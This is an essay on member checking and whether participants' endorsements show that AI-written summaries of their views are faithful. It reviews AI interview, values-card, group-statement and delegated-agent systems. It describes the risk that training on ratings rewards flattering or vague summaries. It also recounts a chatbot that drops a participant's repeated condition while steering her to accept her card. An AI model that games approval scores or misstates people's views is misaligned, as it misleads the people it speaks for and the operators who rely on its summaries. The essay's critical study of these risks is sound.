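# Participant checks of AI-written summaries of their own views

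## Member checking and its use on AI-written summaries

Some AI systems interview people about their opinions, or mediate between people who disagree, and then write a text meant to state what those people think. Operators of these systems often show participants the text before using it and ask whether it represents them. Qualitative researchers have a much older version of this step, called member checking, in which they return data, summaries or findings to participants so that they can confirm, correct or add to them. Researchers have argued for decades about what member checking proves.

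Suppose a city is considering closing a shopping street to cars, and a resident spends ten minutes typing to a chatbot about the plan. She writes that she would accept the closure if the bus kept its stop there, because her mother cannot walk far. She also complains about delivery vans. The chatbot replies with a four-sentence summary, which says that she supports a car-free street, values clean air and safety, has concerns about deliveries, and hopes public transport will stay accessible. Asked to rate how well the summary represents her view on a scale from 1 to 7, she picks 6.

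The summary turns her condition into a hope, leaves out her mother, and adds clean air, which she never mentioned. The city gets the same 6 whether she read too fast to notice these changes, noticed them but didn't bother to object, thought the summary was close enough, or found on reading it that she does care about clean air.

The chatbot is an AI mediator, a language-model system that collects people's views and writes texts on behalf of one person or a group. Its four sentences are an individual summary, a text meant to state one participant's view. If the city had it turn two hundred such conversations into a paragraph that residents could jointly accept, that paragraph would be a group statement. The 6 is an endorsement, a participant's recorded judgement, by rating, vote or signature, that a text represents them. Fidelity is how accurately a text states the participant's view, with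 the right content, emphasis and reasons, and nothing added. A false endorsement is an endorsement of a text that misstates the participant's view, and the resident probably gave one.

### Where the check comes from

Guba (1981) made an early case for member checks in research based on months of watching and talking to people in settings such as schools and clinics, where researchers have no test scores to show sceptics. He proposed credibility, transferability, dependability and confirmability as counterparts to the experimenter's internal validity, external validity, reliability and objectivity. Member checks mainly serve credibility. The researcher tries out data and interpretations on members of the groups they came from throughout the study, and does the same with the whole report before finalising it. Guba called this "the single most important action inquirers can take". Four years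 later, in *Naturalistic Inquiry*, Lincoln and Guba called it the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility". Lane and Bourdo (2026) quote that phrase in *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness*, then observe that the field has no consensus on the matter.

Guba attached conditions to member checking that are easy to overlook. He said researchers ought to document both the checks and how the inquiry changed because of them, so the changes counted as evidence at least as much as participants' approval did. He also recommended other safeguards alongside the checks, including long stays at the site, debriefing by colleagues, comparison of several sources, and a store of recordings against which someone could later test the interpretations. In a footnote, he warned that people may reject findings "for reasons of their own" and may fool the researcher or themselves, but he left that problem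 to other books.

The term "member checking" now covers several rather different activities. In *Member checking*, Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016) sort them mostly by what the participant sees. The table adds the informal restating that interviewers do during the interview, and pairs each form with its nearest equivalent when the interviewer is a language model.

| What the participant gets | What a "yes" can confirm | Nearest equivalent with an AI mediator |
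|---|---|---|
| Verbatim transcript of the interview | The typist heard the words correctly | The chat log |
| Spoken summary during the interview | The interviewer has followed so far | A paraphrase in mid-conversation |
| Write-up of that person's own interview | The reading of one person's account | An individual summary |
| Themes from all interviews, by post or in a focus group | The common findings match this person's experience | A group statement |

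Returning the transcript is the easiest of these checks to evaluate, and it does poorly. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, returned transcripts to interviewees in a study with 51 interviews of senior figures in Canadian health care, and categorised every change the interviewees made. The procedure added little to accuracy. Birt and colleagues point out that even a perfect transcript would not show that the analysis based on it is sound. With a typed conversation, there is hardly anything to check. The checks in the bottom half of the table are harder because the participant has to judge somebody else's wording of what they think.

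### Synthesised Member Checking

Birt and colleagues complain that publications seldom give member checking more than a sentence, and they describe their own procedure, Synthesised Member Checking, in unusual detail. In the study behind it, interviewers asked 63 people recently diagnosed with melanoma, a serious skin cancer, how they had noticed the change in their skin and decided to seek help.

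The team wrote a four-page report in plain language. Each page gave one theme from the whole set of interviews, with anonymous quotations and blank space for comments. Before posting the report, the team asked specialist nurses whether each person was fit to receive it. It excluded 13 people because two had died, seven were too ill, and the nurses were unsure of the addresses of four. The other 50 got two copies, a stamped envelope, and a letter explaining that these were interim results that their comments could still influence. The team asked them whether the results matched their experience and whether they wanted to change or add anything. It recorded who replied and how fully, then coded the comments into the same framework as the interviews and searched them for disagreement.

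Twenty-eight people sent the report back, 16 with substantive comments, eight with brief ones and four with none. Twenty-two did not reply, and younger people were less likely to reply than older ones. Most respondents agreed with the statements, and only a couple disagreed, on two statements. One wrote "not in my case" when asked whether people sometimes think a skin change is not serious enough for a doctor. Another also said no, but blamed the rushed atmosphere at the doctor's surgery, which the team took as support for something it had already found. The researchers had planned to go back to the data for any theme that participants could not recognise, but they never had to.

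The check did not change the analysis, but it did produce new material. Eleven interviewees had said that a health professional at first reassured them about their skin, and the team used the mailing to ask everyone what information would have helped them monitor their moles. Some wanted websites or leaflets, and others said they would not have looked.

It is less clear how strongly this agreement supports the analysis. The 28 people who replied were 44% of those interviewed, and the 16 who made substantive comments were about a quarter. The form presented a finding and asked "Do you agree?", which invites a yes. The main problem is that near-universal agreement would be expected if the analysis was right, but also if tired or polite patients tend to go along with a hospital study. Nobody received a report with a known mistake in it, so the design could not distinguish between these explanations.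 These limits are not particular to Birt and colleagues, who reported enough for a reader to identify them, as most studies do not.

### What the check is for

One difficulty is that researchers want different things from a member check, so the same result can count as a failure for one and a success for another.

Birt and colleagues go back to patients to check that they have understood them accurately. They treat a changing mole as a fact and the patient's understanding of it as a subtler kind of fact, which a researcher can get wrong. Cho and Trent call this transactional validity. In *Reconceptualizing the Member Check Interview*, Koelsch (2013) explains that "truth" here means a coherent understanding of how the participant sees things, not an objective account of social reality. Researchers who take this approach can treat a participant's agreement as evidence for the text and use any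 disagreement to correct it.

In *Developing Rigor in Qualitative Research*, a review of methods in sport and exercise psychology, Smith and McGannon (2018) deny that the check can do this. They argue that researcher and participant are both interpreting, and that neither can set aside their own history to compare the text with a reality independent of interpretation. When the two disagree, the procedure provides no way to decide who is right. Smith and McGannon add that Guba and Lincoln later gave up the theory of knowledge behind their 1985 book, though researchers still cite the book to justify member checks.

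The argument has less force against a summary of someone's opinion than against, say, a psychoanalytic reading of their childhood. The chat log shows whether the resident made her support conditional on the bus stop. Her emphasis and reasons are harder to check. The log doesn't record how much her mother's legs mattered to her compared with the delivery vans, and she may never have compared the two until the chatbot asked.

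Others see the check as something researchers owe to the people they write about. Lane, a researcher, spent nine months in the elementary school where Bourdo was principal while she pushed through a reform that part of her staff resisted. His case study recorded that some teachers found her intimidating. She read it and replied the day he sent it, but he took more than three months to answer. On the drive to meet her, he hardly thought about accuracy and was afraid that she would feel betrayed. At the meeting, she corrected some minor factual errors and called the findings accurate. Lane and Bourdo distinguish empirical trustworthiness (the account is right) from relational trustworthiness (the researcher has protected the person who gave them access), and argue that researchers must attend to both, even when they conflict.

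If a member check is meant as a courtesy or a right, offering it already achieves a good deal. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, a focus group study, the researchers offered 31 participants the chance to review their transcripts in order "to honor participants' ownership of their experiences". Seven accepted, four of them gave minor feedback, and none of the changes affected the analysis. This tested accuracy very little, but all 31 had the chance to object. Thomas (2017), who reviewed the literature on member checks, finds them useful for getting people's approval of quotations and case studies, especially where a researcher cannot guarantee anonymity. Such approval is closer to consent than to evidence, because it can authorise the use of a text that contains mistakes.

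Koelsch wants member checking to be a conversation that changes the people in it. In an earlier project, she had gone back to her participants after more than a year, hoping to hear that she had told their stories correctly. One of them, whom she calls Kira, did not recognise her own voice. Kira had changed since then, and she did not suspect Koelsch of altering her words. Koelsch concluded that researchers had no reason to expect participants to stay the same. In her next study, on young women's unwanted or confusing sexual experiences, she looked for change, among other things. She gave each of five first-year students a write-up of that student's interviews and asked whether it was accurate, whether it was fair and respectful, and whether she had objections or anything to add.

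One student, Trish, had described waking up to find an acquaintance having sex with her after she had passed out drunk. In the first interviews she focused on her own choices. After reading the write-up, she said that what the man did was "really inappropriate". Another student, Caitlyn, said that seeing the word "dissociation" in her write-up for something she had felt made her feel that she wasn't losing her mind. Koelsch counts such changes in favour of the research, but acknowledges that she cannot show conclusively that the research caused them. These changes make it harder to use an endorsement as a measurement. If Trish had rated the write-up after reading it, a high score would have matched the view she had just reached, but perhaps not the one she held when she was interviewed.

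Madill and Sullivan (2017), in *Mirrors, Portraits and Member Checking*, come closest to showing how participants express agreement during a member check. They analysed recordings of member checks from three psychology projects, looking for awkward moments. They suggest that some participants expect research to be a mirror, which reflects a truth about them and which they can correct where it distorts, while others see it as a portrait, an impression shaped by the researcher's view. A man they call Tom, the subject of a psychoanalytic case study on masculinity, compares it to "a snapshot of you frozen in time" and says there is always more to a person than one analysis contains. The researcher then suggests that Tom seems to be endorsing the analysis "broadly speaking", and Tom replies "Broadly speaking yeah yeah", accepting both the endorsement and the qualification that the researcher had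 supplied.

In another recording, a married couple respond differently to a researcher's description of them. The researcher suggests that the kitchen is the wife's domain and that the husband comes in as her helper. The wife agrees and finishes the researcher's sentence, but the husband moves his head from side to side and says he doesn't think it's as clear-cut as that.

Madill and Sullivan treat these moments as opportunities, because disagreement can show what participants care about and what the researcher has missed. That seems right, but the approach can go too far. They cite with approval a study by Turner and Coen, who thought that social events sponsored by law firms were teaching students the lifestyle of a wealthy corporate lawyer. First-year and third-year students accepted the idea, but second-years rejected it. The researchers concluded that the second-years were in the middle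 of the change and so found it hardest to admit. That may be true, but if both acceptance and rejection count as support for a reading, participants have no chance to refute it.

### The charge of tokenism

The most common complaint about member checking is that it is mostly for show. Smith and McGannon cite a count from three North American sport psychology journals in which the share of qualitative studies using it rose from 21% in the 1990s to 50.3% in 2000–2009. Yet they report that it is nearly impossible to find a paper in the field that discloses any disagreement. Participants may really have agreed with everything, but Smith and McGannon offer several other explanations. Participants may skim a long document and say it is all correct, to save time or to please the researcher. They may hide that they have not understood it. They may also defer to the researcher as an expert; the anthropologist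 Sue Estroff suspected that patients accept a researcher's account of them much as they accept a doctor's decision about treatment.

Participants may also endorse an interpretation when they agree with only a minor part of it. Koelsch retells a case from the sociologist Michael Bloor in which a participant warmly endorsed the researcher's interpretation. This would have counted as a successful check without further questions, which showed that the participant was enthusiastic about a very minor point and had missed the central argument.

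Researchers also have reasons not to press participants for a thorough check. Lane admits that when he emails participants his write-ups, he sounds more eager than he feels and secretly hopes they will decline to read them.

Thomas found little evidence in the published literature that member checking improves findings. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* (2025), written partly for journal editors and reviewers, lists the belief that qualitative research requires member checking as one of ten common misperceptions. It adds that participants are often badly placed to judge findings once researchers have anonymised them, aggregated them and removed their context.

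Defenders have two replies. The first is that researchers should carry out the check properly and report it. Birt and colleagues themselves warn of "tokenistic involvement", and they argue that a check's value lies in reporting who answered, who didn't, and what the researchers did about dissent. A more demanding format can also draw out more from participants. For *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, a study of Indigenous perspectives in British Columbia, six of the original interviewees worked through the analysis with members of the research team, using construction paper, posterboard and coloured markers. They confirmed some themes, but also led the team to revise concepts that did not fit their experience and to merge ideas that overlapped. This shows that a member check can change a result, though it took six willing people and a hands-on session, which is much more effort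 than a rating on a 7-point scale.

The other reply is to give up on verification. Smith and McGannon would replace member checks with "member reflections", in which researcher and participant explore gaps and contradictions without expecting either to certify the other. *From member checking to collaborative reflection* describes interviews in which clinicians discussed a plain-language summary of a study they had taken part in. The stated aim was to leave the study's results unchanged. Both are sensible uses of a participant's time, but neither justifies citing participants' ratings as proof that a text is faithful, as an operator does by publishing an average score for "represents my view".

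### What changes when a language model writes the summary

Cost shaped much of the practice described so far. Birt and colleagues note that researchers often leave member checking to the end of a project, when little money remains, and that individual interviews are impractical in a large study, which is why their patients all received the same four pages. A language model can write a separate summary for each of ten thousand people, who can rate it before they leave the conversation. At that scale, however, anyone is unlikely to go through each participant's objections, and participants have to express as a number much of what they could have written in the margin.

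Checking a summary immediately avoids the problem that Koelsch had with Kira. The resident sees her summary while her own words are still on the screen, so she can easily compare them. But she has little time to reconsider her answers. A medical student in one of Madill and Sullivan's recordings says that after an interview you go home and think of all the things you could have said, and the melanoma patients had months to do that. Someone who checks a summary within a minute can catch a misreport of what they just typed, but is less likely to catch an answer they would take back on reflection.

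When a chatbot runs the check, no researcher is present. Birt and colleagues list coercion as a risk when a researcher is there, because it is hard to disagree with someone face to face. Participants might answer a chatbot more frankly, since it has no career riding on the study and no feelings to spare, but experiments are needed to show how much more freely people object to a machine. The drawback is clearer, because a chatbot check can miss what a researcher would notice. Madill and Sullivan could call Tom ambivalent because they had him on video, and they saw the husband's head move before he spoke. A rating scale would record Tom only as a 5 or a 6. The check also lacks someone like Lane, who drove ninety minutes with a bad conscience, knew the participant and felt answerable to her.

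Another of Guba's safeguards, the store of raw recordings, works better for typed conversations than it did in field research, because a typed conversation leaves a complete record. A third party can compare the summary with that record without relying on the participant. This would catch the clean air and the missing condition. But it tests the summary only against what she typed, which may not cover all of her views.

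Developers can train a language model on participants' ratings of its summaries, which has no real precedent in earlier member checking. A human researcher may learn to phrase things so that participants agree, but this happens slowly, over a career, and other people read the work. A developer can have a model write many summaries, collect the scores, and adjust the model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. This makes the summaries more faithful if people give high scores only to faithful ones, but if they also give high scores to text that is flattering, fluent or too vague to be wrong, the model will produce more of that too. For example, "She cares about her neighbourhood and wants a solution that works for everyone" would fit the resident, but it would also fit nearly everyone else in the city. Average ratings would rise in either case, so a rise alone would not show whether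 the summaries had become more faithful.

### From endorsement to representation

People who present an AI-written text as the voice of its participants infer from the participants' endorsement that the text represents them. This conclusion follows if five things are true.

1. The rating is about fidelity. The resident might instead be scoring how well the summary reads, how reasonable it makes her look, or how pleasant the conversation was.
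2. People notice misstatements. She has to see that "if the bus keeps its stop" has become "hopes public transport will stay accessible".
3. People report the misstatements they notice. Seeing the change does no good if she gives a 6 anyway.
4. The text did not change the view. If she came to care about clean air because the summary said she did, her endorsement is sincere and still no evidence of what she thought beforehand.
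5. Individual endorsements add up to a group's. Two hundred residents who each accept a paragraph may accept it for incompatible reasons, and those who would have objected may have left.

The last of these matters only for group statements. The others affect every endorsement to some degree. A convenient measure is the likelihood ratio, the rate at which people endorse faithful texts divided by the rate at which they endorse unfaithful ones. If the ratio is 1, an endorsement is no evidence that the text is faithful, however many people give it.

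Endorsements are weaker evidence that a summary is faithful when people miss misstatements or don't report them, as some made-up figures show. Suppose 95% of people endorse a faithful summary. Of those who get an unfaithful one, half notice, and half of those who notice say so. Then 25% object and 75% endorse, so a faithful summary is only about 1.3 times as likely to be endorsed as an unfaithful one (0.95 / 0.75). If 80% of all summaries are faithful, an endorsement raises the chance that a given one is faithful from 80% to about 84%. If instead 90% of people noticed the misstatement and 90% of those said so, only 19% would endorse an unfaithful summary. A faithful summary would then be five times as likely to be endorsed, and an endorsement would raise the chance to about 95%.

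A high endorsement rate is compatible with both situations, so an operator cannot use it alone to tell which one is occurring. Someone has to know in advance which summaries are wrong. The direct way to arrange this is for an experimenter to put planted errors, or deliberate misstatements, into some of the summaries and count how often participants catch them.

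## How AI systems ask participants to endorse a text

Operators of existing systems usually ask people whether a text represents them, without planting errors in it. They ask in such different ways that the headline figures are hard to compare. One system asks people to rate an interview and shows them no text. Another sends out the text before the person it represents has seen it. A finding that 89% of participants felt well represented is hard to interpret without knowing what they were shown and what the system would have done if they had said no.

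### Interviews that end with a rating

Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, describe an open-source platform on which a language model interviews people by text chat. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. In a long prompt (written instructions given before the conversation starts), they told it to act as a professor of qualitative methods who asks open questions and never suggests answers.

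Their main study was about what makes life meaningful. In August 2024 they recruited 466 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, in proportions that matched the US population. They randomly assigned each person to either the chatbot or a plain form with three open text boxes. The chatbot asked up to about 30 questions on the main topic. When the participant had nothing more to add, it asked her to look back at the interview and judge "how well does it summarize what gives you a sense of meaning", by typing a number from 1 (poorly) through 2 (partially) and 3 (well) to 4 (very well) into the chat. The chatbot was instructed to ask next what the government could do to make her life more meaningful, even if the rating was low.

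The "it" in that question is the interview participants had just completed, since the model wrote no summary in this study. One participant, who agreed to let the researchers publish her transcript, talks about her children and her job at a rehabilitation centre for addicts, and gives a 4 at the end. Most of the content is hers, but the chatbot comments on nearly every answer before asking the next question, and some of its comments are grander than what she wrote. For example, she writes that her son is easily hurt, so she gets him to slow down and breathe before they talk, and the chatbot replies that she seems to be "fostering open communication and emotional intelligence". Her 4 rates the whole conversation, so readers can't tell from it what she thought of the chatbot's comments.

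The interviews also scored high, averaging 3.58. For comparison, Geiecke and Jaravel asked the other group to rate, on the same scale, the answers they had typed into the boxes, and those averaged 3.45.

The second number is more useful. Participants were rating their own words, minutes after writing them, and still took off more than half a point. No interviewer or model had reworded what they wrote, so they can't have been marking down someone else's misstatements. Presumably they felt they had left things out or put them badly. This matters when interpreting a summary's score of 3.5 out of 4 for representing people, because people give their own words about the same score.

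The interviews' lead of 0.13 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, but it is only about a fifth of the spread between individual ratings. Greater coverage is a more likely reason for the lead than fewer misquotations, since the typed answers contained no misquotations. People wrote an average of 460 words in the interviews and 190 in the boxes. Two doctoral students in sociology independently compared 20 pairs of interviews and typed answers. In 75% of their 40 judgements, they found that the interview gave a deeper understanding of the person, and they preferred the typed answer once. The participants' own ratings of the two methods differed much less.

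### When the interviewer also writes a summary

Like the meaning-of-life study, the general prompt that Geiecke and Jaravel offer other researchers ends by having participants rate the interview, with no summary. Their prompts for three other topics have the model summarize what the participant said and then ask the participant to rate that summary.

In one of these studies, 107 Americans explained why they had chosen their education and occupation. The model wrote "a detailed summary of the answers" and asked participants how well it described their reasons, again from 1 to 4. The average rating was 3.78. In another, about 390 Americans spoke with a voice model about whether the Biden administration or outside forces had caused the recent inflation. The model summarised their view of the administration's role and asked how well the summary reflected it. The average rating was 3.60, based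 on 363 interviews, because a technical fault cut off some of the others before the rating. The third prompt, for interviews in April 2025 about the second Trump administration's policies, also ends with a summary and a rating question.

None of these prompts includes a step for correcting the summary. The careers prompt instructs the model to end the interview once it has the number, and the inflation prompt does the same with a closing code, so a participant who gave a 1 could not say what was wrong. The resident from the car-free street, whose summary presented her condition about the bus stop as a hope, could only have chosen one of four numbers before receiving a goodbye message.

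The difference between 3.78 and 3.58 doesn't show that people like a written summary better than an interview alone, because the studies had different topics and samples and didn't randomly assign people to get a summary or not. Reasons for choosing a career are probably easier to state than the meaning of one's life.

Small changes in wording also make ratings harder to compare. In the last week of June 2024, Geiecke and Jaravel ran 422 interviews in French about the coming parliamentary election, and participants rated how well the interview so far summarised their point of view. The average was only 3.31. French voters' views may have been harder to capture, or the voters may have been less generous. But the scale was also different. A 2 meant that the interview described the person's reasoning adequately, while the American version said "partially". Someone who found the interview adequate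 could pick 2 in French without meaning it as criticism, but would more likely pick 3 in English.

Geiecke and Jaravel also asked new people to judge material from earlier interviews. They used a language model to help extract twenty chains of reasoning from critics and fifteen from supporters in the 800 interviews about the Trump administration. One of the critics' chains runs from tariffs to higher prices for essentials to financial strain. The researchers then recruited 300 new people, showed each of them the list that matched their own opinion of the administration, and asked how well the survey had covered their reasons. Among critics, 82% answered that it covered all the major ones, as did 76.5% of supporters. Everyone else chose "partially" over the option that it did not cover them.

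This resembles member checking in which participants see common themes, except that the people checking had not taken part in the interviews. Their answers can show that the list fits people with similar opinions, but not that the model represented the original 800 fairly. People may also find it hard to call a list of twenty arguments for their own view incomplete. Answers to questions about single items varied more. Among the critics, 87.9% fully agreed with the chain about tariffs and prices, while only 47% of the supporters fully agreed with its counterpart, in which tariffs bring back manufacturing jobs.

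*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared AI interviews with an ordinary questionnaire. In autumn 2025, 571 people in Germany talked to an AI interviewer about migration, by voice or by typing, then filled in a standard set of survey questions on the same subject and evaluated both. Those who completed the interview rated it at least as highly as the questionnaire. The average excludes people who gave up in annoyance, which matters because completion rates differed between the voice and chat versions.

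A questionnaire is also an easier baseline to beat than a person's own words, because it covers only what the researcher thought to ask. Beating it supports the method in general but is little evidence that any particular account of a person is right.

Such scores apply to a particular model and prompt together, so they may not carry over to another system, and switching to a better model can make the combination worse. Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5, which OpenAI released shortly before their fieldwork, with the prompt they had developed for GPT-4o. The newer model lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so the team went back to GPT-4o.

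### A card that the participant can revise

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give participants more say over the text. Their procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, is meant to collect people's values and use them to train language models. They tried it on 500 Americans, recruited to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three awkward messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. The messages came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

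The interview is designed to draw out more than slogans. If someone starts with a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask about a time when the person made a choice of this kind, or about somebody they admire, and then ask what that person paid attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value roughly as a set of things that someone attends to when choosing because attending to them is part of living well, and not merely a means to something else.

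A separate prompt turns the answers into a "values card" with a title, a sentence about what ChatGPT should do, and a short list of things to look out for. The chatbot shows participants the card, asks whether it accurately reflects what they value, and invites changes until they are satisfied. The whole procedure took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants got as far as a card.

In principle, this is a much better check than a rating from 1 to 4, because participants can explain their objections. Its value depends on how the chatbot responds to them, and the one complete conversation that the paper prints is not encouraging. The participant, a Christian, begins by calling abortion murder. She later recalls a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She says she was scared then, and that she now thinks about how others would feel and turns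 to the Bible for guidance. Her card, titled "Religious Adherence", says that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. Its list includes feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she never mentioned, and omits the feelings of other people, which she did mention.

She answers "Yes exactly" but adds that it should apply only if the user is a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replies that the card is specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users, and asks whether she is satisfied with it as it is. She says no. The chatbot repeats that the card is about ChatGPT's interactions with her and asks again whether it is accurate. She answers "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanks her for submitting her value but doesn't show a revised card.

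She cared enough about her condition to repeat it three times, but the card omits it. The chatbot's reassurance is also hard to reconcile with the project's purpose, which is to combine everyone's cards into one structure that can guide a model's behaviour towards all its users. The card was supposed to state her view, even if there are good reasons not to adopt it and build a chatbot that supports only Christians in their faith. Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success because the process moved her from a slogan to something more personal, which it did.

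After drafting a card for a participant, the system searches a pool of existing cards for a close match, because the designers wanted to know when two people hold the same value. If it finds one, she sees that card instead, which may have come from another person's interview, and says how well it represents what she cares about. Her own card enters the pool only if there is no match. By the end, 500 participants had produced 85 distinct values. Klingefjord and colleagues later checked these mergers with participants, and 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. This could mean that the matching works, or that the cards are general enough to suit many people.

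After settling on a card, participants read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, about a person who moves from one value to another. They voted on whether the person had become wiser, and these votes connect the cards into the "moral graph" that gives the procedure its name. Participants then took a survey.

The paper's best-known result, that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, appears to come from this survey. The closest question was "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as agreement. The figure is not the share of people who found their card accurate, because the question also covers voting, and a card can express something a person cares about while leaving out a lot. For example, the participant who wanted her card restricted to Christians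 could honestly have answered 5.

The researchers also showed people their own value in the graph between two neighbours, one that other participants had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise, and asked whether its position was fair. A similar share, 89%, said it was, even though the ranking put someone else's value above theirs.

For comparison, the team ran two consultations with 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where participants submit short comments and vote on those of others. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question, which shows that people do not give every consultation the same rating. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the card, though, because one group spent a quarter of an hour with an attentive interviewer who wrote something about them personally, while the other mostly voted on strangers' comments.

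### A statement for the whole group

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, writes group statements. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who argue under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

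The participants usually worked in groups of five and took about fifteen minutes over each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talked to each other. Each spent five minutes privately writing an opinion, 65 words long on average. The machine used all the opinions to write several candidate statements for the group. Every participant rated how strongly they endorsed each statement and, separately, the quality of its argument, then ranked the statements. A ranked-choice count picked the winner. Participants then privately wrote critiques of the winning statement, and the machine used these to write a second set of statements, which the group rated and ranked as before. Finally, each person chose between the winners of the two rounds. The researchers had told them that an algorithm wrote the statements.

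Participants could not edit a statement, and it would be hard to let them, since five people would be editing the same paragraph. They wrote critiques instead. In a critique, unlike with a number, a participant can explain that the statement drops her condition. But she can't insist that it be restored, and the procedure stops after the second round.

The endorsement question was "do you personally agree with this statement?", with seven possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It measures the participant's opinion of the statement, not whether the statement reports what she wrote. The resident might well agree with a paragraph in favour of clean air and safe streets even if it didn't report what she had written.

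Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators. They formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators had training in writing group statements and earned a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants then saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, and they also endorsed its statements more strongly. The machine's statements were longer (126 words versus 105), but they still received stronger endorsement when the researchers controlled for length.

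The human mediators were motivated amateurs rather than professionals, so 56% is only a lead over a reasonable opponent. It also applies only to first drafts, because the comparison included no round of critique. A separate group of 155 outsiders found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. When they judged whether a statement was a fair summary of the opinions, however, there was no reliable difference between machine and human, and that question is closer to fidelity than the one the participants answered.

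The machine uses two language models, which give it an advantage that no human mediator had. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work together. One model drafts a batch of statements, perhaps 32. The other predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, based on what that person has written. The system then holds an election with the predicted votes and shows participants the winners. The developers had trained the predicting model on rankings from earlier participants, and the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. When they removed parts of the system to test their effects, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement.

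So every statement a participant sees has already won a vote on how much the group will like it. This is a sensible way to build a text meant to be acceptable to a group. But as with any system trained on people's ratings, high scores alone don't show that the text represents participants' views accurately.

The rounds of critique give better evidence. In three sets of groups with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later, or because they had worked on it and wanted that work to have been worthwhile. Tessler and colleagues tested this with another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that never received them. The groups ranked the statements higher when the machine had received the critiques,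 even after controlling for length.

This control is the closest that any of these studies comes to the experiment with planted errors. The two texts had the same topic and the same kind of author, and participants had put the same effort into both. The main difference was whether the text took their objections into account, and their rankings reflected this, so rankings depend at least partly on content. The control doesn't show how large a misstatement has to be before people react to it, because a statement that ignores a critique is less responsive but doesn't necessarily misrepresent anyone. Participants could also compare statements side by side, which is easier than judging a single summary on its own.

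Some designs produce several statements instead of asking the whole group to accept one paragraph. In generative social choice, a framework developed by Fish and colleagues, the output is a short list of statements, called a slate. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, credit this work with guarantees that the slate represents people's free-form opinions in proportion. If a tenth of the residents would accept the car-free street only with a bus stop, a slate of ten statements should have room for their view. Each participant judges how well the statement closest to her opinion captures it, rather than whether she could live with a compromise. There is also less reason to make a statement vague, since it doesn't have to please people who disagree with it. However, the city can't learn from the slate what everyone could accept.

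### An agent that speaks first

All the systems so far need the participant to read and answer personally. Low and colleagues think this is what limits these systems, because a person can attend to only so many deliberations. Their platform, Habermolt, removes the limit by letting software take part on the person's behalf, which they call AI-delegated deliberation.

An agent, a language model that can act without step-by-step instructions, first interviews the user. It keeps notes from the interview in a free-text memory, which it uses in every later deliberation. The user also sets how often the agent should look for new deliberations. Each time it looks, the agent joins the open deliberations for which its notes seem sufficient. In each one, it writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the available group statements, and may add its own if an important position is missing. The platform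 then counts the rankings and publishes a winner, all of which can happen without the user knowing that the deliberation exists.

Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent interviews them about the topic first. This seems to be rare, since only 33 of the 906 opinions that Low and colleagues compared by origin followed such an interview.

Habermolt counts an agent's opinion without first asking the user to approve it. Once the agent has submitted an opinion, the user can edit it, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it, and the platform then recalculates the group result. Users can also correct the agent's notes, which changes what it writes everywhere. In this respect Habermolt offers more control than the Habermas Machine, where participants cannot change a contribution during the round once they have submitted it. If a Habermolt user does nothing, the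 opinion stands, and the platform cannot distinguish a user who approves from one who has forgotten about the account.

To bring users back, the platform sends each of them a weekly email with one of their agent's recent actions to review. A language model scores every action the user has not yet reviewed for the risk that it misrepresents her, and the email leads with the riskiest. The model compares each action with the agent's notes, so it can catch an opinion that strays from the notes but not one based on notes that are wrong. If the resident's agent had recorded that she supports car-free streets but left out the bus stop, every opinion it then wrote in favour of car-free streets would match the notes and look safe.

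Low and colleagues counted 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations, or about fifteen opinions per agent. Agents also vote to select the group statements. When the team compared ten ways of producing such a statement, two language models judged how representative the results were. The people being represented did not say, in that comparison, whether they recognised their views in the results.

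### The designs compared

The table shows who or what wrote the text in each design and how participants could respond to it. Generative social choice is not included because it is a method for choosing statements and can be used with different rating questions.

| Design | What the participant judges | Question and scale | Can they change it? | After a "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview on meaning in life (Geiecke and Jaravel) | The conversation itself, with no summary | How well it summarises what gives them meaning, 1–4 | They can add points before rating | The interview moves on | 3.58 on average |
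| Text boxes in the same study | Their own typed answer | The same, 1–4 | They wrote it | No one else's text to correct | 3.45 on average |
| Interviews on careers and on inflation | A model's summary of their answers | How well it describes their reasons or reflects their views, 1–4 | No | The interview ends | 3.78 and 3.60 on average |
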